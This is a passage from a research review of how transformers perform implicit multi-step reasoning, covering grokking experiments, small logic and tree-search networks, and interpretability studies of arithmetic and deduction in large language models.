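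In a harder version, Wang and colleagues withheld some entities' values and gave only comparisons with other entities. The network was right in 99.3% of cases and had worked out most of the missing values internally. Two language models of the time, GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored at most 37.3%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The language models were given the facts in the prompt, whereas the small network had trained on them at length, so the comparison is weak evidence of which system reasons better in general.

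### Facts that work only in one position

Wang and colleagues tested composition using pairs of facts that were both unpractised. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) varied the two steps separately. Its networks first memorised, then combined practised facts in new ways, and eventually could use an unpractised fact in the first step, but never in the second.

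In a further experiment, Ye and colleagues picked some facts and removed every training question that used them as a second step. The network then failed on new questions that needed those facts second, even though it could use them as a first step. It failed whether or not it had also learned the facts individually. In logic, by contrast, a true statement such as "Michelle was born in 1964" can be a premise at any step of a proof.

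Ye and colleagues also showed that the logit lens can mislead. In the memorising phase, it identified the right bridge entity for practised facts 92.1% of the time, although the network could not yet combine those facts in new ways. They therefore tested the internal activation for a bridge entity by moving it from one question to another. If the activation represented Michelle, moving it into a question about someone else's birthplace should make the network give Michelle's instead. This almost never worked in the memorising phase but did work later, mostly in the middle layers. As the network generalised, activations for the same bridge entity in different questions also came to point in similar directions.

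One remedy is to train on more two-step conclusions. According to Pan and colleagues, Abramov and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary text contains too few of them per fact for this kind of grokking, and that adding synthetic ones can raise the ratio enough. This could help with facts that the added conclusions cover, but Ye and colleagues' evidence suggests it would not help with a fact that training never uses as a second step.

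### Whether waiting for grokking is worthwhile

A transformer doesn't need two copies of a fact if all its layers share the same weights, because a fact stored once is then available at every step. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, Kaiyu He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers of this kind in a world like Wang and colleagues', with 40,000 facts. They left 2,000 of the facts (5%) out of the two-step training questions but still taught the model each of them on its own.

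These networks did learn to combine the held-out facts. They fitted the training data by about 100,000 steps. By about 300,000, the logit lens consistently showed the right bridge entity in the middle layers on questions about held-out facts. The networks reliably used it to produce the right answer only after 1 million steps.

Kaiyu He and colleagues then trained another network with full supervision. They added two-step questions that paired each held-out fact with a practised one, using the held-out fact as both a first and a second step. Within 0.3 million steps, whenever this network answered a test question correctly, it had also found the bridge entity in its middle layers. It adapted to new facts in the same way as the network that had trained three times as long. The researchers conclude that the longer-trained network had formed its reasoning path early for practised facts, and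 that grokking extended this path to the held-out facts rather than creating a new way of reasoning.

A third network was trained on extra examples that used the held-out facts only in the second step. Its accuracy on unseen questions also rose late, the usual sign of grokking, but the bridge entity did not appear in its middle layers when it answered correctly.

To test the three networks, the researchers taught them 2,000 new facts together with 8,000 old ones and the two-step conclusions from the old facts. The first two networks could use a new fact in the first step almost immediately. When the second step needed a new fact, they found the right bridge entity but did not reach the answer. The third network memorised the new facts but could not combine them with old ones at all.

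The evidence does not fully support the claim that the first two networks follow identical paths. The claim relies on the logit lens, which Ye and colleagues found can detect a bridge entity that the network does not yet use. Two networks might both contain "Michelle" but use it differently. The tests on new facts make the claim more credible, because the two networks succeeded and failed in the same cases. They are also the best evidence that the third network had learned something different.

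The failure in the second step is the strongest evidence against the idea that the network learned a rule. Shared weights were supposed to remove the need for a second copy of each fact, and they eventually did for the original held-out facts. But a network that had learned the rule "find the bridge, then look up the next fact" should be able to look up any fact it knows. For new facts, this network needed either another long period of grokking or much more training on those facts and their combinations.

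### A shortcut that combines new facts

Success on unpractised facts isn't conclusive either. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) trained networks on single facts without any two-step questions, and the networks failed to combine the facts. After the researchers added one trivial kind of example, in which the input and the answer are the same bridge entity, the networks answered nearly all two-step questions correctly in the simplest setting.

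The reason appears to be that nothing in the original training connects "Michelle" as an answer with "Michelle" as an input. The added examples make that connection. But Lin and colleagues found that even a one-layer network, which adds up a set of scores for each input symbol, could do the task. In that network, the symbol for Barack directly raises the score of 1964, and the symbol for "born in" raises the scores of all dates. Adding these scores gives the right date without the network first finding Michelle.

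They call this a shortcut. As the number of possible first relations grew from one to nine, accuracy fell in the one-layer network, in GPT-2, and in three networks modelled on more recent designs. This would be expected if a subject has direct links to several answers and the network cannot easily select the right one. Smaller initial weights slowed the decline. In the easiest case, though, the shortcut would have scored nearly full marks on a test with new combinations of facts.

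### Grokking in large language models

Grokking is much harder to identify in the pretraining of large models, the stage in which they learn to predict vast amounts of text. According to Pan and colleagues, Li and colleagues (2025) found that grokking in pretraining is "asynchronous and local". The model shifts from memorisation to generalisation at different times for different subjects and groups of data, depending on how difficult and varied they are.

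If that is right, overall accuracy could rise smoothly even as many small transitions occur. Varma and colleagues expected something similar, because realistic tasks involve many circuits with different speeds and efficiencies, and a sharp jump requires a clear gap between one memorising method and one general method. But accuracy would also rise smoothly without any grokking. Researchers could tell the two cases apart only by tracking the circuits for particular skills, as Nanda and colleagues did for addition. Sudden gains during reinforcement learning are similarly hard to interpret.

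Results from small networks also suggest that pretraining may often avoid the long delay before generalisation. Power and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues both found that the gap between performance on training cases and unseen cases closed when data was plentiful. Two-step reasoning may instead suffer from too little relevant data, if ordinary text really has too few conclusions per fact. Pan and colleagues also report that the data needed to learn implicit reasoning grows exponentially with the number of steps, although a curriculum that starts with easier problems greatly reduces the amount.

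### Replacing memory is easier than replacing heuristics

In modular addition, the network went from stored answers to an exact method without first relying on a good but imperfect heuristic. Varma and colleagues say their explanation depends on this, because it assumes there are no intermediate circuits between the memorising and the general ones.

A heuristic is such a circuit. The rule-counting shortcut in Zhang and colleagues' logic puzzles needs few weights and works for most new problems from the same source. Pure memorisation uses more of the network's capacity with every example, but a heuristic does so only if the network must also memorise the exceptions. By extension, the efficiency account predicts that the network will switch to an exact method once it has to memorise enough exceptions. None of these studies tested that prediction, and it gives no reason to expect a switch when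 exceptions are rare or when the network gets them wrong instead of memorising them.

Most grokking experiments would also fail to detect a heuristic, because their held-out cases come from the same source as the training data. Addition modulo 113 is an exception, because the full table contains every possible problem.

In the two-step experiments, networks learn something between memorised answers and a general rule. A network that groks can draw conclusions it has never seen, and patching shows that it does so through an intermediate result. But whether it can use a fact still depends on where that fact appeared in training. Futrell and Mahowald's grammar example is a clearer case of a rule replacing a heuristic, though the improvement there came from a different training objective, not longer training.

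## What does a small network that has learned deduction do inside?

The networks in the two-step experiments had to store every fact in their weights. A network that receives its facts and rules as input only needs to learn how to apply them. Researchers have examined two small networks of this kind in detail. One writes out each step of its reasoning, and the other has to work out much of the answer before it writes anything.

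Maltoni and Ferrara (2025), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, call these two kinds of reasoning horizontal and vertical. Horizontal reasoning is written out along the text as a chain of thought. Vertical reasoning, also called implicit reasoning, happens through the network's layers.

### Five rules and a query

Maltoni and Ferrara's problems consist of five rules and a query, such as

C>D, A>B, B>C, E>F, D>E; does A>F follow?

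Here "A>B" means "if A, then B". The answer is yes, because the rules lead from A through B, C, D and E to F. The letters come from the first 20 of the alphabet and have no meaning. A program makes a problem with the answer "no" by building a chain of five rules, replacing one letter to break the chain, and shuffling the rules.

The network was trained to write out the chain before its answer. For the problem above, the correct output is "A>B,B>C,C>D,D>E,E>F-1", where the final 1 means yes. If the chain breaks early, underscores fill the remaining places and the output ends in 0.

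The network has two layers with one attention head each and no feed-forward parts. After training on 3,072 problems, it solved almost 100% of new ones. Maltoni and Ferrara count about 469 billion possible problems, so the network cannot have memorised the answers.

But most of that variety comes from the choice of letters. There are about 391 million ways to choose seven letters in order, and each choice allows only 1,200 arrangements (five places to break the chain × two ways to break it × 120 orders for the rules). The training set probably contained most of these arrangements, so success on new problems mainly shows that the network can handle familiar arrangements with new combinations of letters.

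### From copying text to applying a rule

The network relies on a circuit called an induction head, which researchers at the AI company Anthropic had already found in language models. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) explain in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that this circuit continues patterns from earlier in a text. If B followed A earlier, the circuit makes B more likely when A appears again.

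If B followed A earlier in a text, predicting B when A appears again takes two attention heads in different layers. The earlier head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of B also records that A came before it. When A appears again, the later head finds the position that records A as the previous token and copies B from there.

This works for any A and B, because the circuit compares tokens instead of storing which pairs are common. Olsson and colleagues tested for induction heads with repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing common pairs does not help. Ablating these heads in small models greatly reduced their ability to use earlier text to predict later text. For large models, the evidence that induction heads explain most of this ability is mainly correlational.

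An induction head's copying can be a guess or a valid inference, depending on what the text means. In ordinary text, copying the B that followed an earlier A is a heuristic, because something else may follow A this time. But in Maltoni and Ferrara's problems, "A>B" is a premise, so writing B after "A>" applies modus ponens.

The network solves the example with three operations, after copying A from the query to get started:

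| Output so far | Operation | Next symbol | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A> | Complete the rule | B | The input contains A>B |
| A>B, | Chain to the next rule | B | B is the conclusion just written |
| A>B,B> | Complete the rule | C | The input contains B>C |
| A>B,B>C, | Chain to the next rule | C | C is the conclusion just written |
| A>B,B>C,C>D,D>E,E>F- | Final check | 1 | F is the query's conclusion |

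To complete a rule A → B, the network has to predict B at the arrow's position. The first layer therefore copies A to that position, and the second layer uses this copy to find the matching rule in the input.

### How good the evidence is

Maltoni and Ferrara traced these operations by examining attention weights and using the logit lens. They also developed a way to decode what an attention head compares and copies. A head multiplies the vector at each position by several matrices. The method approximately reverses one of these multiplications, using only the matrix's strongest directions, then finds the token that the result most resembles.

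They also measured how much attention went to the source their explanation predicts, and found 99.2% in one measurement and 99.8% in another. They did not use ablation or activation patching, so they did not directly test cause and effect. However, information can move between positions only through attention, and this network has just one head per layer. If almost all the attention goes to the predicted source, a competing method could contribute little.

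The decoding is less precise than the attention figures. The expected token was not always among the top two, and the vectors the heads compare contain information about positions as well as letters. The researchers also had to choose how many directions of each matrix to keep.

About 20% of training runs converged within 250 passes through the data. Using six layers, eight heads per layer and feed-forward parts raised the share to 80%. The explanation therefore applies to the successful runs, which Maltoni and Ferrara found to be largely alike inside.

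In one successful run, the network learned the operations at different times. After 30 passes, it could complete and chain rules, but it did this well only near the start of the chain. After 50 passes, it wrote every chain correctly but got only 54.7% of the final answers right. The circuit for the final check had not formed yet, and the network learned the whole task about 15 passes later.

### The same problems without written steps

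Maltoni and Ferrara also trained networks to answer 1 or 0 directly. A six-layer network with feed-forward parts got nearly all its training problems right but did little better than chance on new ones, even when they increased the data from about 4,000 to 150,000 problems.

A likely reason for this failure is that a single digit gives the network much less information about the method than a written chain does. A lack of depth does not explain it, because six layers should be enough for five steps. Networks also fail like this before they grok, so training for much longer might have produced a different result.

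A smaller network succeeded without written steps, but only on an earlier version of the data that contained an accidental clue. In that version, the five rules formed a complete chain when the answer was "yes", and an extra letter broke the chain when it was "no". Problems with the answer "yes" therefore had six different letters, and the others had seven. A two-layer network trained on 36,864 of these problems learned to count the different letters. Maltoni and Ferrara found no induction heads in it.

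A network trained to write out the chain on data with the same flaw still learned to follow the rules. Counting letters reveals the final digit but doesn't help the network write "B" after "A>". This is good evidence that writing out the steps changed the method the network learned, because the shortcut was available in both cases.

### Searching backwards through a tree

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) studied vertical reasoning in a network that finds paths through trees. Each tree has 16 numbered nodes, each with at most two children. The input lists the parent-child connections in random order, then gives a goal and the root, the node at the top. The goal is always a leaf, a node with no children. The network must write the path from the root to the goal. If we read each connection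 as the rule "if the parent, then the child", the path is a proof of the goal from the root.

Suppose the root is 4, the goal is 9, and the path is 4, 8, 2, 5, 9. The root has another child, 13. To write 8 instead of 13 as the next node, the network must already have computed that 8 leads to 9. So although it writes the path one node at a time, it has to do most of the search before the first step.

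The network uses backward chaining. It starts from the conclusion and looks for a rule that would produce it, then for a rule that would produce that rule's condition, and so on. This is easy in a tree because each node has only one parent, so there is only one path to follow up.

The first layer copies each parent's number to the position of its child, and copies the goal, 9, to the last position in the text. The second layer finds 9's parent, 5, and adds it to the last position. The next three layers add 2, 8 and then 4, which is the root. The last position now holds the whole path, so the network can write 8, the node after the root. The researchers call these components deduction heads. They work like induction heads in reverse, since they retrieve what came before a token rather than after it.

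The network has six layers and uses the first for preparation, so it can climb at most five levels this way. Brinkmann and colleagues tested this explanation with causal scrubbing. If it is right, the head in the third layer should always supply the node two levels above the goal. They replaced that head's output with its output from a different tree with the same node in that position, and did the equivalent for the other layers. For paths of up to five steps, the network kept close to 100% of its performance, which is stronger evidence for the explanation than attention patterns alone.

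### When the path is longer than the network

Paths in these trees can have up to 15 steps. For the longer ones, the network also climbs from other nodes in parallel and stores the partial paths at positions it no longer needs, such as commas. Brinkmann and colleagues call these positions register tokens. The goal comes at the end of the input, so the network starts on these partial paths before it has information about the goal.

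It then merges overlapping paths. For instance, if the last position holds the path from B through C to the goal, and a register token holds the path from A through E to B, the network can combine them into a path from A to the goal. The researchers replaced the contents of the register tokens with those from another tree, which had no effect on paths of up to four steps, very little on paths of five, and a large effect on longer ones. They did not work out exactly how the merging happens.

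Merging is not always enough, and the network also uses a heuristic. Its last two layers favour children of the current node that have children of their own. At a fork where one child is a leaf and isn't the goal, the path must go through the other child, so the heuristic is right. If both children have children, the heuristic is only a guess. Such forks are rare on long paths because few nodes are left for side branches. In a 16-node tree, a 13-step path leaves only two.

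The network therefore combines an exact method with a heuristic, and how much it relies on each depends on the length of the path. When Brinkmann and colleagues assumed in the scrubbing test that the network solved long paths by backward chaining alone, it made confident mistakes. When they also accounted for the register tokens and the heuristic, they recovered most of the network's performance on paths of all lengths.

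### What the replication found

In a 2026 revision of their paper, Maltoni and Ferrara replicated the tree experiment and found flaws in it. Brinkmann and colleagues say that they drew their trees uniformly from all binary trees with 16 nodes, but their published program builds the path to the goal first. It then attaches the other nodes in numerical order, so a child always has a higher number than its parent if the parent is not on the path. A connection from parent 12 to child 3 therefore means that 12 is on the path.

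Maltoni and Ferrara trained a network on a version of the task without a written path. It reached 80% to 90% accuracy with this clue, but only about 50% to 60% without it.

Maltoni and Ferrara also dispute Brinkmann and colleagues' report that the network got the complete path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. The scrubbing results for short paths do not depend on that figure. The account of long paths is less certain, because Brinkmann and colleagues found that the partial paths did not fully explain the network's predictions for them. The numbering may be part of the reason.

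### Why the direction of the path matters

The same trees can require either kind of reasoning, depending on the order the network writes the path in. When Maltoni and Ferrara trained their two-layer network without feed-forward parts to write paths from the root to the goal, it reached only 54% accuracy after 50 passes through the data. When they trained it to write them from the goal to the root, it reached 99.7% after two passes. Each step toward the root is a single lookup, and the network again formed induction heads to do it.

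A shallow network could also write a path from the root if its output had room for the search. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that a one-layer transformer can learn to do this by writing the path up from the goal and then reversing it. For graphs in general, *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* proves that, with suitable training data, a two-layer transformer can learn depth-first search, which follows one branch as far as it goes, then backs up and tries another.

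The written path helps the six-layer network learn, even though the network has no written search to copy. Maltoni and Ferrara suggest that the path works as a curriculum, in which the network learns easy cases before hard ones. The last few nodes of a path are close to the goal, so predicting them takes only a short search. After one pass through the data, the network was much more accurate on these nodes than on earlier ones, and it solved only some of the shortest paths. By the tenth pass, it reliably solved longer paths.

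### How far the two networks apply rules of logic

Maltoni and Ferrara's network comes close to reasoning independently of content within its alphabet, since its circuits match letters regardless of which letters they are. But all 20 letters appeared in training, and Maltoni and Ferrara did not test new ones. The network learns a vector for each letter, so a new letter would have an untrained vector that the attention heads might not match correctly. *Understanding the Language Model to Solve the Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Problem* (2024) describes a suitable test, in which a token missing from the training sequences appears one step before the answer.

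The tree network depends more on its symbols. Brinkmann and colleagues gave each node two tokens, one for its role as a parent and one for its role as a child, and the network had to learn which tokens belonged together. They did not test new symbols either. The partial paths also depend on how the nodes are numbered. One register token usually starts its path from node 6, unless that node is a leaf or appears too late in the input. Renumbering the nodes could therefore change which partial paths are available, even though the logical problem stays the same.

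Maltoni and Ferrara's network performs its task almost perfectly, but the task covers only a small part of the problems that definite clauses can express. Every problem has five rules with one condition each, and no letter leads to two others. The network therefore never has to check that both A and B hold before concluding C, or abandon a path that leads nowhere. The tree network's problems do contain forks, but on long paths it relies partly on guesses.

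**Chaining to any depth.** Neither study tested chains longer than those in training, which had at most five rules in one study and 15 steps in the other. A network could in principle keep completing rules and chaining to the next indefinitely. But Maltoni and Ferrara's network learns a separate vector for each position, and its inputs and outputs have fixed lengths. A sixth rule would move the query and extend the text beyond the positions used in training. This could well cause errors, because partway through training the same operations worked near the start of the chain but not further along.

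Other ways of encoding position can help with longer inputs. Urrutia and colleagues' letter-matching network, which used rotary encoding, stayed above 90% accuracy on inputs up to 53 times as long as those in training. But the researchers could not test longer chains of jumps because there were not enough letters.

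## What do large language models do inside when they answer without written steps?

The small networks in the previous section were trained on a single kind of problem. Large language models learn arithmetic and logic as a by-product of predicting text, and they can often complete "226 − 68 =" correctly without writing any steps. The best-known study of how they do this found that they use a large collection of heuristics. Later studies found more order in some of the same models.

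### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues examined four open models with 6 to 70 billion parameters, focusing on the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. This model has a single token for every whole number up to 1,000, so it has to produce an answer such as 158 in one step.

They first looked for the circuit by patching one component's activation at a time from another problem, such as "21 + 17 =", into "226 − 68 =". A component matters if the patch makes 158 less likely or 38 more likely. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position, the equals sign. The feed-forward parts of the later layers then compute the answer. A probe could read the answer accurately at that position only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

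To check the circuit, the researchers set everything outside it to its average activation and measured the score that the model gave the right answer. They scaled this score so that 1 matches the intact model and 0 matches a model with every component set to its average. The scaled score, called faithfulness, averaged 0.96 over the four basic operations. It was lowest for multiplication, at 0.90, even though that circuit had 20 attention heads and the others had six.

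About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5%, were enough to answer correctly, for a total of 3,200 neurons per operation. To see what a neuron responds to, the researchers plotted its activation for every pair of numbers. One neuron in layer 24 responds strongly to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to a remainder, to a pattern of digits such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place, or to two equal numbers. Some respond to only one of the numbers in the problem, for instance when the first is even. These often provide information for later neurons instead of raising the scores of particular answers.

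No single pattern determines the answer, but several together can. In this simplified illustration, four patterns that fit 226 − 68 each add one point to every answer they allow:

| Pattern | 148 | 156 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Result between 130 and 160 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Result ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Result leaves remainder 5 when divided by 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
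| Total | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

In the model, many more neurons take part, and they contribute unequal amounts. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

The researchers matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation to one or more types of heuristic. A neuron counted as a match if at least 60% of the problems that activated it most were ones the heuristic should cover. This standard is fairly loose, and the researchers based the list of types on the neurons' activation patterns, so the 91% partly reflects how broad the list is.

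Ablation gives better evidence. For each type of heuristic, the researchers switched off its neurons and retested problems the model had solved. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems the heuristic covers, and by less on other problems. The model still solved most of the problems the heuristic covers, partly because other heuristics also favoured the right answer. In a second test, the researchers identified the heuristics that should apply to each problem and switched off neurons from those. This reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons from unrelated heuristics.

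The problems the model got wrong had more relevant neurons, on average, than those it got right, so the errors don't seem to come from a lack of relevant heuristics. The neurons raised the score of the right answer slightly less on the failed problems. For example, a neuron might respond to most problems in which the first number is even, but not to 226 − 68.

### How the heuristics developed in training

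Nikankin and colleagues also studied checkpoints of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, from step 23,000, when it first did arithmetic well, to the end of training at step 143,000. The final heuristics appeared gradually. At each checkpoint, the neurons that already had their final role accounted for an average of 79% of all the heuristic neurons' contribution. Switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint, so there was no sign of another mechanism that could do the arithmetic without them.

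Training added to Pythia's heuristics and refined them but did not replace them, whereas in small networks trained on modular addition, an exact method replaced stored answers. The researchers suggest that models may become stuck with simple strategies learned early, and that better arithmetic may require fundamental changes to training and architecture. One training run on general text is limited evidence for this. The model kept its method over 120,000 more steps of the same training, but the run did not test how it would respond to different data or a different objective.

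### Heuristics as parts of a digit-by-digit method

People usually add long numbers digit by digit. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Modular Arithmetic* that language models do something similar, and that some of the heuristics may be parts of this method.

They looked for neurons whose activity depends on the digits in one place. For example, a neuron belongs to the units circuit if its activity reliably differs between problems with 7 + 1 in the units place and problems with other digits there. They then moved one circuit's activations from one problem into another. Suppose the two problems are 347 + 231 = 578 and 261 + 512 = 773. If the units circuit determines only the last digit, moving its activations from the second problem into the first should change the first answer from 578 to 573.

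This happened in 51% of the additions with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, compared with 33% for the tens circuit and 68.5% for the hundreds circuit. Across three models that represent each three-digit number as a single token, the rates for addition and subtraction ranged from 7.5% to 68.5% and were lowest in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. When an intervention had an effect, it usually changed only the intended digit, which is hard to explain if the neurons are an unorganised collection.

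The circuits are much less precise than those of Nikankin and colleagues. In the smaller Llama 3, about 60% of the neurons in each layer belonged to at least one digit circuit. The researchers also report each circuit at whichever selection threshold worked best.

A more serious gap is carrying, which the main experiments left out. In a further test, the researchers moved the units circuit's activations from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12, into 347 + 231. If the circuit also handled the carry, the answer should have changed from 578 to 582, but the probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582. The circuit therefore seems to supply the 2 but not the carried 1. Some unidentified mechanism must handle the carry, so the digit circuits alone are not a complete method of addition.

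Baeumel and colleagues compared their circuits with the heuristics by examining the 20 most selective neurons per circuit in each of ten layers. A neuron that responds to even results was in the units circuit, as expected, since the last digit determines whether a number is even. A neuron that responds to results from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds circuit. This check was small and informal, and some of the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues listed don't fit the explanation. For example, remainders on division by 7, 9, 11 and 13 depend on all the digits of a number.

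### Addition by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose a different algorithm for some of the same models. They studied three models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J, an open model from 2021, got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2%, and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%.

The researchers found that the models represent a number $a$ approximately by nine quantities. One is proportional to $a$ itself, and the other eight are

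$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right)\ \text{and}\ \sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right)\quad\text{for } T=2,\,5,\,10,\,100.$$

Each pair is like a clock hand that goes round once every $T$ numbers. A point that circles while moving along a line traces a helix, so the researchers call this representation a generalized helix.

To add 36 and 59, a model can add the angles, as Nanda and colleagues' small network did. On the clock with a period of 100, 36 hundredths of a turn plus 59 hundredths makes 95 hundredths. This gives 95 only approximately, because neighbouring numbers are just 3.6 degrees apart. On the clock with a period of 10, six tenths of a turn plus nine tenths makes one and a half turns, which gives a last digit of 5. Neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart there, so small errors matter less. The linear part helps distinguish 95 from 195, a distinction that modular addition doesn't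 require.

The evidence for the helix is causal. The researchers ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's activation with the helix's nine-quantity approximation of the activation for the right one. At best, this raised the right answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the full activation, 6.13 for the nine directions that best summarise the activations statistically, and 3.09 for a polynomial of the same size. The statistical summary worked better than the helix for multiplication by 1.5, integer division and a simple equation, so number representations probably have structure that the helix does not capture.

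In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices of the two numbers to the final position. The feed-forward parts of layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how these parts build the new helix. They suspect the network uses the same trigonometric identities as in modular addition. They also say rotation could be one method among several, since the helix for the sum had less influence on the answer in Llama 3.1 than in the other two models.

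Rotation and heuristics are partly two descriptions of the same neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled each neuron's input with waves such as

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi(a+b-5)}{10}\right),$$

which is highest when the sum ends in 5 and still 0.81 when it ends in 4 or 6. If we plot a neuron like this over all pairs of numbers, it looks like a heuristic for a last digit. The open question is whether the neurons as a whole form an exact method. GPT-J gets about a fifth of two-digit sums wrong, so it at least carries out any such method imprecisely.

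### Separate paths for size and last digit

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024 (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). They built a replacement model that imitates Claude's feed-forward parts with 30 million features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to recognisable concepts, such as "ends in 6". They traced which features influence which others in the replacement, then tested the result by suppressing or activating features in Claude itself.

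Claude works on 36 + 59 along two paths at once. One path estimates the size of the answer, combining "something near 36" and "something near 60" into "a sum near 92". The other works out the last digit, which is 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate leads to the right answer if it is off by less than five.

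The second path uses the addition table for single digits, which the model has memorised. The model uses the same table entry in very different texts. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for 6 + 9 was active when Claude predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume dates from 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This part of the model's arithmetic depends on the digits and not on the subject of the text, much as a rule does.

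When the researchers asked Claude how it had reached 95, it wrongly said it had used the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. They traced the features again as it gave the answer in this conversation and found the same two paths. They attribute the mismatch to models learning to describe addition from people's written explanations, but learning to add by a separate process. A model's description is therefore poor evidence of how it computed an answer.

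### Two steps without writing

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude answers a two-step factual question. Claude correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have found Texas first or linked Dallas directly to Austin.

The researchers found both. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to favour "Austin". The Dallas features also favour "Austin" more directly. To test the first path, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found in a similar question about Oakland. Claude then answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. Ye and colleagues used a similar swap to test for a bridge entity in their small networks.

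The result shows that a language model can reach and use an intermediate conclusion without writing it down, but not how often this happens. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are the successes. Even for those, they describe only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Getting from Dallas to Austin through Texas also depends on facts about the world, whereas a deduction should work for any premises.

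### Circuits for syllogisms and implications

Researchers know less about how language models carry out deduction. In one of the first studies, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) examined syllogisms, such as the earlier argument that all whales breathe air. They found modular circuits in which some components retrieve the premises and others assemble the conclusion, according to *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026).

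In *A Implies B*, Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) studied rules more like definite clauses. A typical problem has two rules, "A or B implies C" and "D implies E". The facts are that A is true, B is false and D is true, and the question is whether C is true. After four or six worked examples, the model has to write a short proof, which here begins "A is true".

The researchers analysed the model just before it writes A, the first word of this proof. By then, the model must have found the rule about C and chosen the fact that makes the rule's condition true. When the models got an "or" problem wrong, their first word was always wrong, which means they must have done much of the reasoning before writing it.

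To find the circuit, they compared this problem with one that asks about E instead of C. The first word should then be D. They replaced the output of each attention head with its output from the second problem and measured how far this pushed the model from A towards D. In Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, four groups of heads stood out:

| Group of heads | What one typical head does |
|---|---|
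| Rule-locating | Directs over 85% of its attention from the query to the conclusion of the matching rule |
| Rule-moving | Carries information about that rule to the position where the answer begins |
| Fact-processing | Directs about 60% of its attention to the sentence with the relevant fact |
| Decision | Directs about 80% of its attention to the letter that the proof should begin with |

The circuit does little until the model reaches the question. It then works backwards from the query to the rule, and then to the fact, like the backward chaining in Brinkmann and colleagues' tree network. Hong and colleagues found the same four groups in Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 27B.

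A model with a neat circuit can still make mistakes. Gemma 2 9B got 83% of the proofs right on "or" problems and Mistral 7B got 70%, and both did worse on "and" problems. Gemma 2 27B got 86% right on a mixture of the two. Small three-layer networks trained only on this task were nearly perfect, although their components mixed the steps together.

The circuit also does not show how a model handles "or". The researchers analysed the two smaller models only on "or" problems, which a model could solve by finding the facts named in the relevant rule and picking one that is true, without treating the word "or" specially. Gemma 2 27B, which they tested on both connectives, has additional heads that respond to the logical operator. These heads did not seem to exist, or to matter much, in the 9B model.

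### Variables that stand for any symbol

A rule of inference applies whatever its letters stand for, so a network that follows one needs something like variables. Yang and colleagues (2025) report such a mechanism in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In their account, attention heads in early layers represent tokens as abstract variables, based on the relations between the tokens. Heads in the middle layers predict the next variable in the pattern, much as an induction head predicts the next token. Heads in later layers then retrieve the token that the predicted variable stands for.

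Suppose a text contains several made-up groups of three tokens in which the first and last are the same. An ordinary induction head can't complete a new group of this kind, because those tokens have not appeared together before. A head that works on variables can predict that the third token will repeat the first, whatever the tokens are. But continuing a pattern is not deduction, and this mechanism does not explain how a model works out whether "A or B" is true.

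### Eleven rules in four models

Chen and colleagues tested a wider range of logic. Their 20,000 pairs of problems cover 11 laws of propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". In one problem, A is true, B is false and C is "not A or not B", and the model must immediately give the truth value of C, which is "true". In the other problem of the pair, B is true, so the right answer is "false". About half the problems need a second step, in which the model must combine the first result with another fact.

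The facts came either before or after the question. The table gives percentages for the first problem in each pair and for pairs in which the model solved both problems.

| Model | Accuracy, facts first | Accuracy, facts last | Both solved, facts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4 | 74.4 | 76.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.0 | 74.2 | 75.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.1 | 66.7 | 35.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 | 60.3 | 38.4 |

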